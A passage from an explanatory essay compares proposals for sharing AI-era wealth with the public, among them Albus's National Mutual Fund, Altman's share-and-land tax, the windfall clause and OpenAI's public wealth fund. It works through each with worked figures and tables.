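President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead, though the White House had published no details as of July. Officials considered putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund or adding them to the children's accounts, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. Divided among 70 million accounts, that comes to about $860 per child.

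OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 and might donate shares to start it, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owns part of a company benefits when the company grows, so it might regulate the company more leniently.

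The table compares the schemes on the four questions.

| Scheme | Where the money comes from | Who owns the assets | Can a citizen sell them? | Is the payment guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Mutual Fund | Federal Reserve credit | The public fund | No | No, it varies with profits |
| Personal Investment Program | Federal Reserve credit, through local banks | Each citizen | Presumably, after repaying the loan | No |
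| Universal basic income | Any source, usually taxes | It needs no assets | There is nothing to sell | Yes, while the law lasts |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | Oil revenue and past returns | The state | No | No, the legislature sets it |
| US children's accounts | Government, families and donors | Each child | Yes, from age 18 | There is no regular payment |
| Sanders's AI fund | A one-time tax, paid in shares | The public fund | No | No, it depends on company dividends and share values |

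### Is income moving from workers to owners?

Albus's arguments for spreading ownership all become stronger if a smaller share of the country's income goes to workers. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the United States. Berggruen and Gardels quote the economist Branko Milanovic, who says capital's share of income has risen in most countries since the 1990s. They also cite an Economic Policy Institute estimate that US productivity has grown by 86% since 1979 and hourly pay by only 27%.

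Labor's share of income can fall without mass unemployment. If total income grows by 4% in a year and pay by 3%, a 50% labor share drops to 49.5%, even if everyone keeps their job and gets a raise. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence that AI had caused widespread disruption in the labor market.

Shareholders also don't receive everything that workers lose. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out, and computer chips lose value much faster than buildings. Part of any fall in labor's share may therefore reflect the cost of replacing equipment, and no fund could pay that money out as a dividend.

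Still, small changes in the share involve a lot of money. Total US income is more than $30 trillion a year, so one percentage point is more than $300 billion, or about $1,100 per adult. That is roughly what Sanders hopes his fund would pay each person.

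## How his plan differs from Altman's American Equity Fund and the windfall clause

Albus's National Mutual Fund would have used Federal Reserve credit to pay for new plant and equipment. Two newer plans would also share the gains from AI with the public, but without borrowing. The American Equity Fund, which OpenAI's head Sam Altman proposed in 2021, would tax large companies and landowners every year and pass the proceeds to citizens. The windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford proposed in 2019, is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous.

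### Buying shares or taking them

Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has a million shares, each worth $100. If Albus's fund pays $2.5 million for 25,000 new shares, the company has $2.5 million more to spend on machines. It is worth $102.5 million, and each share is still worth $100. Under Altman's plan, the company would issue about 25,600 new shares and give them away. It would still be worth $100 million, so each share would drop to $97.50, and the existing owners would lose the $2.5 million that the public gained. The windfall clause would take cash from later profits and require no new shares.

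But Albus's plan would also burden other people. Mandatory savings would make workers put off spending for five years, and competition from the new factories would cut the profits of people who own the old ones.

His plan also adds to investment only if companies are short of money. Albus thought private investors would not pay for automation on the scale he wanted, but they are paying for it in AI. Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports a projection of more than $1 trillion in AI-related investment worldwide this year, nearly $600 billion of it in the United States. A public fund that bought new AI shares today would mostly replace private buyers. The public would get a stake, but the country would get few extra factories, and the fund would still owe the money it borrowed.

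### Where the $13,500 comes from

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) argued that AI would shift power from labor to capital, so governments should tax capital. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of private land in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment in dollars and shares and could spend it on anything.

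Altman estimated that the payment would reach about $13,500 after ten years. He used a figure of 250 million adults and assumed that company and land values would double over the decade and that the tax would reduce them by 15%.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
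| After the 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Payment per adult | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

The estimate counts every company, although only large ones would owe the tax. It also assumes the fund would pay out all its tax revenue each year, so the fund would not build up savings as Alaska's does.

The 15% fall is probably too small. A plot of land that earns $50 a year and sells for $1,000 returns 5%. If the owner must also pay 2.5% of its value in tax each year, a buyer who still wants 5% will offer only $667, a third less. A 15% fall would make sense only if land earned about 14% a year. By the same reasoning, shares that pay 3% a year would fall by 45%. With both corrections, the yearly payment is about $9,500. Cuts in other taxes, which Altman hoped for, would make these falls smaller.

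He also wanted to phase the tax in, with the full rate applying only after the economy had grown by 50%. He noted that growth of that size had last taken 13 years. Reaching it in ten would require growth of 4.1% a year.

Altman's payment depends heavily on asset prices, and would be $6,800 if they did not double. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a sell-off in AI shares on November 5, 2026, left the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, about 12% below its October record. If all American companies lost that much value, Altman's payment would fall by about $1,000, and people who had kept their earlier shares would lose money on those too. They would still receive something, whereas Albus's fund could pay nothing in a bad year.

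### Objections to the share tax

An investor who never bought or sold would own 22% less of a company after ten years of the tax, and about half as much after 27. Altman would address this by keeping the rate well below the average growth of companies. If a company's value grows by 7% a year, its existing shareholders still gain about 4.3%. If it does not grow, they lose 2.5% a year.

Paying the tax in shares helps a young company with no profits because it doesn't use the company's cash. But for a company worth 20 times its yearly profit, a tax of 2.5% of its value equals half that profit.

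Altman was more worried that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. A company with $10 billion in spare cash could lower its tax by $250 million a year by giving that cash to its shareholders. He offered no solution, and the problem puts his fund at a real disadvantage to Albus's plan, which was meant to get more factories built.

Companies might also move abroad. Altman suggested a test based on how much of their revenue comes from America, so that moving would not exempt them. This seems like a good answer for companies with many American customers, although the government would need some way to make a foreign company issue shares, perhaps by threatening to shut it out of the American market.

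Private companies have no daily share price. Altman would let those with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue build up a tax bill until they went public, and pay it in cash if they stayed private too long. But someone would have to value the company to calculate the bill, and its owners would argue for a low figure.

For land, Altman suggested using either federal or local assessors. If too many sale prices in an area were far from the local estimates, the government would revalue the other properties there. That would catch careless assessors, but most city land sells with a building on it, so assessors would still have to guess how much of the price was for the land. Altman conceded that this might be too difficult and that the government might have to tax buildings as well, at a lower rate. Unlike a tax on land alone, that would discourage building.

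### From a yearly tax to a one-time gift

Altman's later ideas have been less precise. In 2024 he wondered on a podcast whether everyone should get "universal basic compute", a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, to use, resell or donate. TechSpot noted that he never gave further details, and Berggruen and Gardels could not see how anyone would divide it up in practice. Most people would presumably sell their share and receive cash that rose and fell with the price of computing.

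He has also become less enthusiastic about basic income, though he organized a trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the change to an interview on April 30, 2026. Weeks, who criticizes such plans in an online newsletter, quotes him as now wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

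The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed that month would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first money would come from, and suggests Altman's share tax as one possible source. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

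By July, OpenAI was considering giving the government 5% of its shares and wanted other AI companies to do something similar, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *FT*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, adds that Altman had raised the idea with President Trump and that it might need an act of Congress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the possible gift at 1% to 5% and says it would need no taxpayer money.

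OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each person would get about $6. Altman's 2021 tax would have collected almost as large a stake in two years and kept collecting after that. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders cites OpenAI's proposal to support his own bill, which would be mandatory and take a stake ten times as large.

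The gift could also benefit OpenAI. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* quotes the Financial Times as saying the offer was meant to "secure good relations with the administration".

Futurism objected that a public wealth fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. This risk is minor when the payment is $6 a year, but it would be serious if people lived on the money. Altman's earlier plan was somewhat safer because more than a third of the payment came from land.

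### A promise made before the money exists

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits before any of them had a serious prospect of earning them. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would then be legally binding. The money would benefit humanity and might pay for retraining or for community service that the market does not reward. Cullen O'Keefe later reviewed a draft of Altman's essay, so Altman very likely knew of the clause.

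The amount a company owes depends on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the paper's preliminary schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It pays 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at roughly $120 trillion today, the 20% rate would start at a yearly profit of $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever made.

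The paper gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Above 1% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

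The company gives away slightly less than 10% of its profit. Divided among roughly 10 billion people, that is about $49 each.

A company might sign because the promise looks cheap in advance. If it had a 1% chance in 2019 of earning such profits by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year. (Discounting at exactly the 10% they state gives about $1 billion, but a large company could afford that too.)

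The low expected cost also matters legally, because American courts judge a corporate donation by what managers could reasonably expect when they agreed to it. The promise should therefore be lawful even if it eventually costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper compares it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

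This argument weakens as AI companies grow, so the best time to sign the windfall clause was probably 2019. If the chance of a windfall is 10% rather than 1%, the expected cost of the promise is ten times as high, and shareholders have a better reason to object.

### Would the companies ever pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall than the windfall clause, and the clause could reduce what a company owes if its taxes are already very high. They argue that the clause needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority, and that it can send money across borders, which most taxes do not. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a "middle-ground approach" and adds, as another reason to share AI profits, that they depend on training data people produced over centuries.

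Evasion is a more serious problem. Suppose the company in the example splits into two, each with a profit of $2.5 trillion. Neither reaches the 20% rate, so together they owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. A well-written contract would count companies with the same owners as one. It would be harder to stop a company from keeping its profits low by spending more or moving them abroad. Altman preferred a tax on market value partly because companies can disguise, defer or offshore their profits, which is also a good argument against the windfall clause.

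O'Keefe and colleagues reply that careful drafting and monitoring would prevent some evasion, but admit that the clause probably can't deal with a company that deliberately breaks its promise. A company could also try to renegotiate. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later capped what its investors could earn. In October 2025, it reached an agreement with regulators that made it easier for investors to profit, according to Fortune (2026). The nonprofit kept control and a stake then valued at $130 billion, so the public purpose did not disappear. But the terms changed once a lot of money was involved.

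AI companies may also never make windfall profits. OpenAI expected to lose roughly $14 billion in 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners, and if several companies sell similar models, competition could pass most of the gains to customers. O'Keefe and colleagues present enormous profits only as a possibility, and a company that never makes them would owe nothing under the windfall clause. Altman's tax would still raise money in that case, because it also falls on land and on the companies that use AI.

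The three plans compare as follows.

| | National Mutual Fund | American Equity Fund | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is compelled? | Workers, through mandatory savings | Large companies and landowners | Nobody, until a company signs |
| When does it pay? | When profits exceed the cost of the loans | Every year, at a rate that rises as the economy grows | When a company's profit passes 0.1% of world output |
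| Who benefits? | Adult US citizens | US citizens over 18 | People everywhere |
| Who owns the shares? | The public fund | Citizens, who receive new shares each year | The company's existing shareholders |

### If one company earns most of the gains

Suppose the company that earns $5 trillion a year is American, worth $100 trillion, and has driven many of its competitors out of business.

Altman's tax would collect $2.5 trillion worth of the company's shares a year, or $10,000 worth for each of the 250 million adults he counts. People who needed cash would have to find buyers for their shares, but the company could buy them all back with half its profit. Nobody outside the United States would receive anything. If the company were foreign, it might still meet Altman's test for the tax because of its American sales.

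The windfall clause would deliver its $488 billion to people everywhere, but only if this company had signed it. The clause would raise nothing from the company if only its competitors had signed.

A company with $5 trillion in profit can pay for its own factories, so Albus's fund would benefit only if it already held shares bought years earlier, when the company still needed money and nobody knew it would succeed. A fund that invested widely might well have bought them. If it owned 5% of the company and the company paid out half its profit, the fund would receive $125 billion a year, or $500 per adult before loan costs.

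The fund would also still owe the money it had borrowed to invest in the companies that failed. A 5% stake in the winner would be worth $5 trillion, probably enough to cover those debts. Without that stake, the fund might need a government rescue.

Under the Personal Investment Program, a citizen whose chosen fund held the winner could become rich, while one whose fund had missed it could be left with nearly worthless shares and a loan to repay. The single fund Albus first proposed would handle this case better than his later individual accounts, because everyone would share whatever part of the winner the fund owned.
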